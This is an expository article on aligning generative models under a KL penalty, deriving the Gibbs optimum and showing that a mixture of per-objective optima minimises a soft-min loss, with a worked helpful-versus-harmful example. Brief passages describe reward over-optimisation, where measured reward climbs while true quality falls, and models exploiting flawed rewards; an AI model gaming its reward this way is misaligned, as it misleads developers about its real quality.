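# Aligning a base model to several objectives: why a mixture of KL-regularised optima minimises one soft-min loss

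## Base models, objectives and the KL penalty

Generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, first learn to imitate a large body of data. Developers then adjust them for a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully, drawing what a caption describes, or proposing molecules that bind to a given protein. In this second stage, called alignment, developers want better results on the objective but also want to keep what the starting model can already do, such as write fluent text. They usually balance these aims by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the adjusted model has moved from the starting one.

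For a single objective, the best compromise has an exact formula. But most applications have several objectives that conflict. For example, a chatbot that answers every request will sometimes do harm, but making it as safe as possible means it refuses many requests. One way to handle the conflict is to find the best compromise for each objective separately and then draw outputs from a mixture of the results. It is not obvious whether such a mixture is itself the best solution to any single problem.

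### Models as probability distributions

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over complete answers. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) builds its whole theory of such models on that definition. Diffusion models, the other main family, start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an output such as an image or a molecule. This output is also a random draw from a probability distribution, which is all that the mathematics of the KL penalty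 requires.

The base distribution p₀(x) is the probability of output x before alignment. "Base" often means a model trained only on raw text, but KL-penalised training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The argument applies to both. A high probability under p₀ means that an output is typical of the model's training data, but not necessarily true, useful or safe, which is why developers then align the model.

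### Costs, rewards and a four-answer example

A cost f(x) measures how badly output x does on some objective. A reward is the negative of the cost, r(x) = −f(x), so minimising the cost is the same as maximising the reward. Papers on language models mostly use rewards, while papers on optimisation mostly use costs. The values may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, a laboratory simulation, or a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people would prefer.

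Since outputs are random, the natural score for a model with distribution q is its expected cost, the average over everything it might produce:

E_q[f] = Σₓ q(x) f(x)

Suppose a prompt asks for something risky and only four answers are possible. Each answer has two losses, unhelpfulness (f₁) and harmfulness (f₂), both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Base probability p₀ | Unhelpfulness f₁ | Harmfulness f₂ |
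|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful but harmful | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| B: a safe refusal | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C: safe partial help | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D: useless and harmful | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

C is safe in the everyday sense, and its harmfulness score of 0.3 represents the small risk in any partial help. The base model's expected unhelpfulness is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73. The same sum for harmfulness gives 0.63. Both figures are poor, mainly because the most likely answer is D.

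### Training on the reward alone

If a developer minimises only expected unhelpfulness, the optimal model puts all its probability on the least unhelpful answer, so it gives answer A every time. Minimising only harmfulness produces answer B every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states the general rule that, without a penalty, the optimum puts probability one on the single highest-reward output. The survey calls this preference collapse, because answers that a minority of people would have preferred disappear.

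With only four answers, all scored correctly, the collapse just makes the output monotonous. A real model has an enormous number of possible outputs, and its reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Some of those outputs are strange but happen to score well, and hard optimisation tends to find them. Lambert's examples of runs that went wrong include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. According to Raheja and Pochhi, as the model moves away from its starting point in such a run, the measured reward typically keeps climbing, while the true quality rises, peaks and then falls.

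Rewards can produce small oddities. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to outputs with creature words. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI does not discuss KL penalties, so the case is evidence about the side effects of rewards, but not about whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

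### KL divergence

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take a base model that gives two answers equal probability, p = (0.5, 0.5), and an adjusted model with q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

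KL(q‖p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Swapping the two distributions changes the result:

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

People often speak of "KL distance", but a true distance would be the same in both directions.

The gap between the directions widens as q becomes more extreme. If q = (1, 0), KL(q‖p) is only log 2, about 0.693, but KL(p‖q) is infinite, because p produces the second answer half the time and q never does. Minimising KL(q‖p) can therefore give a q that concentrates on one part of p and leaves out the rest, whereas minimising KL(p‖q) requires q to give some probability to everything p can produce. Textbooks call the first behaviour "mode seeking" and the second "mass covering". Ordinary training on example texts is mass covering because it minimises the divergence with the data in first place and the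 model in second, as Fan (2026) explains in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the contrast between these labels holds when q must come from a family too restricted to match p, as when a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two humps. If q can take any shape, minimising either direction of the KL recovers p. They find that in KL-penalised training, the number of good answers that survive depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards and base probabilities, and much less on the direction of the KL.

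### The penalty and its temperature

With a KL penalty, the developer looks for the distribution q that minimises

E_q[f] + λ KL(q‖p₀),

where λ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the base. Here q comes first, so the average runs over the adjusted model's own outputs. That makes the penalty easy to estimate during training: sample some outputs from the current model, compute their log-probabilities under both models and average the differences. It also sets a hard limit. If the base gives an output probability zero, any q that produces it has an infinite penalty. Penalised training can change how often the base's outputs appear, but it cannot add outputs that the base rules out.

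In the four-answer example, a model that collapses to always giving A has an unhelpfulness of 0 and a divergence from the base of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61. The unchanged base has an unhelpfulness of 0.73 and no penalty, so its total is 0.73 for any λ. With λ = 1, the collapsed model's total is 1.61, which is worse than the base's. With λ = 0.1, its total drops to 0.16, which is better. In both cases the best q lies between these two extremes, and has a closed form: multiply each base probability by exp(−f(x)/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

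Fan and others call λ the temperature, a term from physics, where formulas of this form describe how particles spread over energy levels. As λ rises, the objective has less influence and the model stays closer to its base. The sampling temperature in many chatbot interfaces works a little differently. Raising it, as Aboulalaâ describes, moves the next-token probabilities towards equality across the whole vocabulary, whereas raising λ moves the model towards its base distribution, whatever shape that has.

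An early sign that the KL penalty keeps a model's output close to natural language came from an accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training a model to write positive text when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also changed the sign of the KL term in a way that preserved the pull towards natural language, and the model wrote negative text that still read as language.

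Work on image generators has tested the penalty more deliberately. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow instructions about the number, colour and position of objects, and raised its accuracy from 63% to 95%. Runs without the penalty reached an equally high reward, but the images got worse by other measures of quality. When the reward was a model of human taste, removing the penalty did not reduce quality, but variety collapsed. Training took longer with the penalty, but a properly tuned penalty did not lower the reward. *AR-GRPO* (2025) ran a similar test on a model that builds images token by token. Removing the penalty raised precision, which tracks the quality of individual images, but recall, which tracks their variety, was very low at 0.32, and the images as a group drifted further from the original distribution.

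The KL penalty is less widely used than it was. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, most systems that learn from human preferences through a reward model use it, but Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes for reasoning models and agents that drop it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation, and the penalty can slow learning. The developers of TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the coefficient to zero. Theorems about KL-penalised optima describe models trained with the penalty and apply only loosely to models trained without it.

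### Several objectives at once

Each objective k, from 1 to n, has a cost fₖ and can have its own temperature λₖ. Solving the penalised problem for objective k alone gives a distribution qₖ, the per-objective optimum. In the example, at low temperatures, q₁ almost always gives answer A and q₂ almost always gives answer B.

D is as harmful as A and less helpful, so there is no reason to choose D over A, whatever the priorities. A, B and C cannot be ranked this way, because moving from any one of them to another improves one cost and worsens the other. These three make up the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The same idea applies to whole models, with expected costs replacing the costs of single answers.

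To form a mixture, choose weights π₁ to πₙ that add up to one, pick an objective k at random with probability πₖ, and then sample an output from qₖ. The probability of output x is then

q_mix(x) = Σₖ πₖ qₖ(x).

A mixture draws each answer from one of its component models rather than blending their answers. With equal weights and very low temperatures, the user in the example gets A half the time, B half the time, and almost never C. The expected loss is then 0.5 for both unhelpfulness and harmfulness, whereas a model that always answered C would have a loss of 0.3 on each. Judged by these losses, the mixture is not on the Pareto front, although each component model is the best possible for its own objective.

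If each objective has its own best distribution, a mixture of those distributions is the exact optimum of one KL-penalised problem. The loss in that problem is a soft minimum of the separate costs, so it is low for any output that does well on at least one objective. Tan, Lyu and colleagues gave the result in this form in October 2025, in *Distributional Multi-objective Black-box Optimization for Diffusion-model Inference-time Multi-Target Generation*. They were working on diffusion models that design drug molecules, where a candidate should bind to its target protein, be easy to synthesise and resemble known drugs.

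## Proof for one objective: the best distribution reweights the base exponentially

With one objective, the quantity to minimise is

F(q) = E_q[f] + λ KL(q‖p₀)

where q can be any probability distribution on the outputs. The closed form given earlier, called the Gibbs (or Boltzmann) distribution, is

q⋆(x) = p₀(x) exp(−f(x)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σₓ p₀(x) exp(−f(x)/λ).

The normalising constant Z is the average of exp(−f/λ) over the base model's outputs.

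Tan and colleagues call this solution well known. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit it to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. Control theorists found the same formula in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently, according to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*.

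### The proof, line by line

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the result for rewards by rewriting the objective as a single KL divergence plus a constant. The same steps work for costs. Both terms of F are averages under q, so they fit into one sum:

F(q) = Σₓ q(x) [ f(x) + λ log( q(x)/p₀(x) ) ].

Take λ outside the sum:

F(q) = λ Σₓ q(x) [ log( q(x)/p₀(x) ) + f(x)/λ ].

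Since f(x)/λ equals −log exp(−f(x)/λ), the cost can move into the denominator of the logarithm:

F(q) = λ Σₓ q(x) log( q(x) / [p₀(x) exp(−f(x)/λ)] ).

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator sums to Z instead of 1. By the definition of q⋆, the denominator equals Z q⋆(x). Substitute that and split the logarithm:

F(q) = λ Σₓ q(x) log( q(x)/q⋆(x) ) − λ log Z · Σₓ q(x).

The probabilities q(x) sum to one, so

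F(q) = λ KL(q‖q⋆) − λ log Z.

Z depends on the base, the cost and the temperature, but not on q, so q affects only the KL term. That term is zero when q = q⋆ and positive otherwise. Therefore q⋆ is the only minimiser, and the minimum of F is −λ log Z.

The positivity of KL divergence is the only property the proof uses, and it follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, where the two sides are equal only at t = 1. Set t = q⋆(x)/q(x) and sum over the outputs that q can produce:

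−KL(q‖q⋆) = Σₓ q(x) log( q⋆(x)/q(x) ) ≤ Σₓ ( q⋆(x) − q(x) ) ≤ 0.

Equality requires the ratio to be 1 at every output that q can produce, and then the two distributions are the same.

Fan takes the other common route, which uses calculus. Add a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero:

f(x) + λ [ log( q(x)/p₀(x) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0.

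Solving for q(x) gives p₀(x) exp(−f(x)/λ) times a constant, and the constraint fixes the constant at 1/Z. A zero derivative does not guarantee a minimum, so this proof must also show that the objective is convex. The rewriting proof avoids that step and also shows that the total for any other distribution q exceeds the minimum by exactly λ KL(q‖q⋆).

### The four-answer example

In the risky-prompt example, both objectives have a temperature of 0.1. The table shows the factor that multiplies each base probability and the result after dividing by Z.

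| Answer | p₀ | exp(−f₁/0.1) | q₁ | exp(−f₂/0.1) | q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful but harmful | 0.2 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 |
| B: a safe refusal | 0.3 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 1 | 0.984 |
| C: safe partial help | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| D: useless and harmful | 0.4 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |

For unhelpfulness, Z₁ is about 0.205, and nearly all of it comes from answer A. For harmfulness, Z₂ is about 0.305, and nearly all of it comes from answer B.

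The minimum total for unhelpfulness is −0.1 × log 0.205, or about 0.158, of which 0.007 is expected cost and 0.151 is the KL penalty. The model that always gives A has a slightly higher total, 0.161. The difference matches the formula λ KL(q‖q₁), which gives 0.1 × log(1/0.976), or about 0.0025. The optimal model has the lower total because giving C 2.4% of the time reduces the penalty by more than it raises the expected cost.

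Dividing one probability by another removes Z:

q⋆(x)/q⋆(y) = [ p₀(x)/p₀(y) ] · exp( −[f(x) − f(y)]/λ ).

Two outputs with equal costs keep the same relative odds as in the base model. D is a third more likely than B both in the base model and under q₁, although both are very rare under q₁. If one output's cost is λ higher than another's, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of e, about 2.72, from their value in the base model. The temperature λ is therefore in the same units as the cost, and whether a given value is large or small depends on the scale of the cost.

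### Conditions and limits

The proof requires λ to be positive and Z to be finite and above zero. Z meets this condition when there are finitely many outputs and all costs are finite. For infinite sets, where sums may become integrals, *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* (Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues, 2022) proves that Z is finite for every positive λ if costs are never negative. In that case exp(−f/λ) lies between 0 and 1, so its average, Z, does too. Z is also finite when some costs are negative, as long as the costs have a lower bound.

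If the loss has no lower bound, there may be no best distribution. Suppose the base is a standard normal distribution and the reward is x², so the loss is −x². Shifting the base by m raises the expected reward by m² and the KL penalty by λm²/2. If λ is below 2, a larger shift always improves the objective, and Z is infinite.

If a reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential, Z is infinite at every temperature. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error in a reward has such a tail, some models can reach an arbitrarily high measured reward while being no more useful than the base, despite the KL penalty. The reward models they tested had tails consistent with light-tailed errors, so the result is more a warning about possible future rewards than a description of those models.

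The optimum gives zero probability to any output that the base rules out, and positive probability to every other output with finite cost. In the example, q₂ still gives the useless and harmful answer about 6 times in 100,000. Lowering the temperature makes such outputs rarer, but only an infinite cost rules one out, by making its factor exp(−f/λ) zero.

As λ falls towards zero, q⋆ concentrates on the lowest-cost outputs among those the base can produce. If several outputs tie for lowest cost, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities. The minimum total, −λ log Z, falls towards the lowest cost, which is 0 for unhelpfulness in the example. As λ grows without limit, every factor exp(−f/λ) approaches 1 and q⋆ approaches the base. The minimum total then rises towards the base's expected cost, 0.73.

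The exponential form also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. If the penalty is λ KL(p₀‖q) instead, the optimum is

q(x) = λ p₀(x) / ( f(x) + c ),

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives this solution in terms of rewards and calls it implicit, because one must still solve for the constant. Probability now falls much more slowly as the cost rises. At the same temperature of 0.1, the optimum for unhelpfulness gives A about 90% of the time and D almost 4%, compared with less than 0.01% for D under q₁. Perlaza and colleagues explain the connection: reversing the KL is equivalent to keeping the usual direction and replacing the cost with its logarithm, after adding a constant.

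### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for q⋆ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and divides by the total probability of the evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), the base is the prior, exp(−f/λ) is the likelihood and q⋆ is the posterior.

The evidence Z₁ can be read as an approval rate. Suppose a judge approves each answer x with probability exp(−f(x)/λ). If f measures only unhelpfulness and λ is 0.1, the judge always approves A, approves C about 5% of the time, and approves B or D about once in 22,000 times. Z₁ is the share of the base model's answers that the judge approves, about one in five. If we sample from the base model until the judge approves an answer, the approved answer has exactly the distribution q₁, and this takes about five draws on average.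 Halving the temperature λ has the same effect as requiring two independent approvals of the same answer.

The likelihood must be a probability, so costs cannot be negative. Korbak and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is never above zero. A developer can usually meet this condition by adding a constant to every cost. This multiplies every factor exp(−f/λ) by the same amount, which cancels when we divide by Z, so the optimum does not change.

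Korbak and colleagues argue that this view explains the KL penalty better than reward maximisation does. The view separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can fail independently. They also point out that some methods get comparable results by moving a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward.

But they acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. They also acknowledge that it gives little help in choosing settings such as the temperature. The Bayesian reading restates the same theorem, so it cannot show that a particular cost measures the right thing.

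### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms in the formula for q⋆ and solving for the cost gives

f(x) = −λ log( q⋆(x)/p₀(x) ) − λ log Z.

The last term is the same for every output, so the optimum and the base together determine the cost up to a constant.

One can also start from a distribution that nobody obtained by optimisation. Take any q that is zero wherever p₀ is zero, and define the cost as −λ log(q(x)/p₀(x)). Then exp(−f/λ) equals q(x)/p₀(x), Z equals the sum of the q(x), which is 1, and the Gibbs formula returns q. An output that the base can produce but q cannot gets an infinite cost. (On an infinite output space, KL(q‖p₀) must also be finite.)

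For example, suppose a developer wants a model that gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.1, this distribution is the optimum for losses of 0.139, 0, −0.179 and 0.208. B has zero loss because its probability is the same as in the base model, and C has a negative loss because it becomes six times as likely as in the base model.

Every such distribution is optimal for some cost, so we learn little about a model from knowing only that it is optimal. A mixture of several optima must also be optimal for some single cost, so the useful task is to find the form of that cost.

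Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used way to train language models on human preferences, relies on this backwards step. The older method first trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, then applies KL-penalised reinforcement learning to that reward. Reward-model training usually assumes that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

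Rafailov and colleagues replace each reward in this expression with λ log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + λ log Z. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so it cancels in the subtraction. This matters because computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer. What remains is a loss that contains only the model being trained and the base:

−log σ( λ log[ q(y)/p₀(y) ] − λ log[ q(y′)/p₀(y′) ] ),

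where y is the answer that people preferred. The developer can minimise it with ordinary supervised training, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. The figure for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was 57%.

### From the optimum to a trained network

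The proof covers every possible distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them. Training may also stop before it finds the best one. Fan notes that practical algorithms such as PPO optimise substitutes for F, and does not claim that they reach q⋆.

Soft best-of-n sampling approximates q⋆ without any training. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the base model produces n answers and a program picks one with probability proportional to exp(−f/λ). The KL divergence between q⋆ and the resulting distribution is at most a constant divided by n, but the model must generate n answers for every prompt.

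The equation F(q) = λ KL(q‖q⋆) − λ log Z still holds when q is a network, so the best network of a given design is the one with the smallest KL(q‖q⋆). Fan describes another approach, which minimises KL(q⋆‖q) by training on the base model's outputs, weighted by exp(−f/λ). The two approaches give different results only if the network cannot represent q⋆.

A further problem with DPO is that its derivation assumes the model can represent the optimum for the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely, and it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less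 likely.

If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to match them. At θ = 0.2, for instance, the average reward is 1.94, below the base's 2.00, whereas θ = −0.2 would have raised it to 2.07. This failure occurs even with unlimited, accurate comparisons of this kind. The two-stage method cannot end below the base's average reward if it finds its optimum, because the unchanged base is always one of its options. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables, which did better than the original in their tests on language models.

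Even without DPO, a model with limited capacity can end up far from its target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. KL-penalised training of eight random base models pushed the share of valid outputs towards 100%, but variety collapsed and the models ended up far from the target. Other bigram models were much closer to the target, so the bigram design alone did not force this result. But the models with the lowest KL(target‖model) produced valid outputs only 43% of the time on average.

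## Proof for several objectives: the mixture of optima minimises one soft-min loss

Tan and colleagues find the single cost for which the mixture is optimal by writing the mixture as the base distribution times a factor and taking the logarithm of that factor. The result is a soft minimum of the original costs.

### The mixture as a reweighted base

The optimum for objective k is

qₖ(x) = p₀(x) exp(−fₖ(x)/λₖ) / Zₖ.

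Substitute this into the mixture, q_mix(x) = Σₖ πₖ qₖ(x). Every term contains p₀(x), which comes out of the sum:

q_mix(x) = p₀(x) W(x), with W(x) = Σₖ (πₖ/Zₖ) exp(−fₖ(x)/λₖ).

W(x) is the probability of output x under the mixture divided by its probability under the base. If W(x) is 2, the mixture produces x twice as often as the base.

The coefficient πₖ/Zₖ combines the share of draws the developer gives to objective k with a correction for how well the base already does on it. In the risky-prompt example, with equal weights and both temperatures at 0.1, the coefficient is 0.5/0.205, or about 2.44, for unhelpfulness and 0.5/0.305, or about 1.64, for harmfulness. The base refuses more often than it gives the helpful but harmful answer, so refusals need a smaller boost to make up half of the draws.

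| Answer | p₀ | W | q_mix | −log W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful but harmful | 0.2 | 2.44 | 0.488 | −0.89 |
| B: a safe refusal | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.492 | −0.49 |
| C: safe partial help | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1.59 |
| D: useless and harmful | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 8.59 |

### The loss and its optimum

The last column of the table is the soft-min loss:

L(x) = −log W(x) = −log Σₖ (πₖ/Zₖ) exp(−fₖ(x)/λₖ).

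Now treat L as an ordinary cost and look for the distribution q that minimises

E_q[L] + β KL(q‖p₀),

where β is the outer KL coefficient. The theorem for one objective applies, with L in place of f and β in place of λ. The optimum is proportional to p₀ exp(−L/β), which equals p₀ W^(1/β). When β = 1 this is p₀ W, the mixture.

For β = 1 there is also a direct proof, which does not need the earlier theorem. Put both terms into one sum:

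E_q[L] + KL(q‖p₀) = Σₓ q(x) [ −log W(x) + log( q(x)/p₀(x) ) ]

= Σₓ q(x) log( q(x) / [p₀(x) W(x)] )

= KL(q‖q_mix).

The mixture is therefore the only minimiser, and the minimum is zero. The total for any other model is its KL divergence from the mixture.

In the example, the mixture has an expected loss of −0.645 and a divergence from the base of 0.645, which add up to zero. A model that always gives A has a lower expected loss, −0.89, but its divergence from the base is 1.61, so its total is 0.72. The unchanged base has zero divergence, but its total is 3.27, mainly because it so often gives answer D.

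This proof requires the same conditions as the proof for one objective, for every λₖ and Zₖ. The costs need not be smooth, and they may conflict completely. They may also have different units, since dividing each cost by its own temperature gives a dimensionless number.

For other values of β, the exponent 1/β applies to the whole sum, and the result is generally not a mixture of the same qₖ. For example, if β = 1/2, squaring W creates cross terms such as exp(−f₁/λ₁ − f₂/λ₂), which favour outputs that do well on both objectives.

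### A sign error in the published constant

Tan and colleagues write the factor in a more compact form,

W(x) = Σₖ exp( −(fₖ(x) − cₖ)/λₖ ),

where the constant cₖ absorbs πₖ/Zₖ. For the two forms to agree, exp(cₖ/λₖ) must equal πₖ/Zₖ, so

cₖ = λₖ log(πₖ/Zₖ).

The paper gives λₖ log(Zₖ/πₖ), which has the opposite sign. With that sign, the coefficients in the example would be Zₖ/πₖ, or 0.41 and 0.61, instead of 2.44 and 1.64. The optimum would then produce A about 30% of the time and B about 68%, although the developer asked for an even split between the two objectives.

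The error does not undermine the theorem. Replace πₖ/Zₖ with any positive numbers aₖ, and the optimum at β = 1 is proportional to

p₀(x) Σₖ aₖ exp(−fₖ(x)/λₖ) = Σₖ aₖ Zₖ qₖ(x).

This is still a mixture of the same components. The constants only determine the weights, and component k has weight aₖZₖ / Σⱼ aⱼZⱼ.

The error does not affect the paper's experiments either. Zₖ is too hard to compute there, so Tan and colleagues set cₖ to the worst value of objective k found so far. The implied shares then depend on those values and on Zₖ, and need not match any πₖ a developer intended.

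### What the terms mean

Tan and colleagues describe L as the negative log-likelihood of a Boltzmann distribution. The negative log-likelihood of an output is minus the logarithm of its probability, which for the mixture is

−log q_mix(x) = L(x) − log p₀(x).

L is therefore the mixture's negative log-likelihood relative to the base. The full negative log-likelihood can be lowest for a different output. In the example, A has the lowest L because the mixture raises its probability by the largest factor, but B has the lowest full negative log-likelihood because it is slightly more likely than A under the mixture. A developer who used the full negative log-likelihood as the loss would count the base twice, once in the loss and once in the penalty. The optimum would then be proportional to p₀ q_mix, which gives A about 39% of the time and B about 60%.

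"Minimising" here means choosing a whole distribution. Choosing the single output with the lowest L would return A every time, whereas the mixture returns A 49% of the time. The equality holds for random sampling from the mixture. The practical version of Tan and colleagues' algorithm instead picks the best available candidate, a step the theorem does not cover.

The condition β = 1 may look arbitrary, but it has a simple interpretation when all objectives have the same temperature λ. Multiply the whole problem by λ, and it becomes

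E_q[λL] + λ KL(q‖p₀).

Here λL is a soft minimum in the same units as the costs, and the KL coefficient is λ, as in each separate problem. Setting β to 1 therefore keeps the penalty for moving away from the base unchanged and matches its coefficient to the temperature inside the soft minimum. When the temperatures differ, there is no common unit to convert back to, and the match holds for costs divided by their temperatures.

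Every such distribution is optimal for some cost, so the result is informative because L has such a simple form. L depends only on the output's n costs and n fixed constants, so a program given these can compute L without the output's probability under any model.

The term "soft minimum" also has a precise meaning. Let gₖ(x) = fₖ(x)/λₖ − log(πₖ/Zₖ), which is the cost of x on objective k in units of temperature, shifted by a constant. Then

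minₖ gₖ(x) − log n ≤ L(x) ≤ minₖ gₖ(x),

because a sum of n positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large. With two objectives, L is never more than log 2, about 0.69, below the smaller of the two shifted costs. For answer A these are −0.89 and 9.51, and L is −0.89. For C they are 2.11 and 2.51, and L is 1.59. C gets some credit for doing moderately well on both objectives, but much less than A gets for doing perfectly on one.

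A is as harmful as possible, but this has almost no effect on its loss. The soft-min loss is therefore the wrong target for a developer who needs every answer to be both helpful and safe, even though the mixture minimises it exactly. The expected costs support the same conclusion. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of its components' accuracies, so it can never exceed that of the best component. The same argument applies to costs, so the mixture in the example averages about 0.5 on both.

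Chan and colleagues also list a second problem that the mixture solves. It is the distribution q that minimises Σₖ πₖ KL(qₖ‖q), the average divergence of the components from q. The proof is again a single identity:

Σₖ πₖ KL(qₖ‖q) = Σₖ πₖ KL(qₖ‖q_mix) + KL(q_mix‖q).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the mixture. Because q is the second argument of the KL, this is the mass-covering direction. The problem involves neither the base nor the costs, so it applies to a mixture of any models. The soft-min result is more specific because it connects the mixture to the costs the developer started with.

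### Why a minimum appears

The soft minimum arises naturally if the choice of objective is part of the problem. Suppose a system draws a pair, consisting of an objective k and an output x, and pays only the cost of x on the objective it drew. Let r(k, x) be the probability of the pair. Before alignment, the pair has probability wₖ p₀(x), where the prior weights wₖ add up to one. The system then minimises

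E_r[ fₖ(x)/λₖ ] + KL(r‖w p₀).

The theorem for one objective works for pairs just as it does for single outputs. The best distribution over pairs is

r⋆(k, x) = wₖ p₀(x) exp(−fₖ(x)/λₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼZⱼ

= [ wₖZₖ / Σⱼ wⱼZⱼ ] · qₖ(x).

The system draws objective k with the probability in square brackets and then samples from qₖ. Its output distribution is therefore a mixture of the per-objective optima, although we did not require it to be one.

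To see where the minimum comes from, solve the problem in two stages. The KL divergence for pairs splits into the divergence for outputs, KL(q‖p₀), plus the average divergence for the choice of objective once the output is known. For a fixed output x, the best choice of objective contributes

min over r(k|x) of Σₖ r(k|x) [ fₖ(x)/λₖ + log( r(k|x)/wₖ ) ] = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(−fₖ(x)/λₖ).

This is the minimum −λ log Z from the proof for one objective, with objectives in place of outputs and a temperature of 1. Without the logarithm on the left, the system would always pick the objective on which x has the lowest cost in units of temperature, giving an ordinary minimum. The penalty for departing from the prior softens this minimum. The remaining problem is over outputs alone, with the soft minimum as its cost and a KL coefficient of 1, so the derivation also gives the condition β = 1.

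*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes the same replacement in the equations for planning a sequence of actions. A KL or entropy term turns the hard minimum over actions into the form −log Σ exp(−cost), and scaling up the costs recovers the hard minimum.

When the objective is not fixed in advance, the mixture shifts weight towards objectives that are easy for the base. The share of component k is proportional to wₖZₖ, and Zₖ is large when the base often produces outputs with a low fₖ. In the example, equal prior weights give shares of 0.402 for unhelpfulness and 0.598 for harmfulness.

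| Answer | Fixed half-and-half draw | Soft-min with equal wₖ |
|---|---|---|
| A: helpful but harmful | 0.488 | 0.392 |
| B: a safe refusal | 0.492 | 0.588 |
| C: safe partial help | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| D: useless and harmful | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

To restore the even draw, the prior weights must be proportional to πₖ/Zₖ, here 0.598 for unhelpfulness and 0.402 for harmfulness. The division by Zₖ in the definition of L applies this correction and so cancels the advantage of the easier objective.

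The shift in the example is modest because Z₁ and Z₂ are similar. If Z₁ were 0.001 and Z₂ stayed at 0.305, an uncorrected soft minimum with equal prior weights would draw from q₁ only about 0.3% of the time. A developer who omits the Zₖ correction could therefore lose a hard objective almost entirely.

### The earlier theorem in control theory

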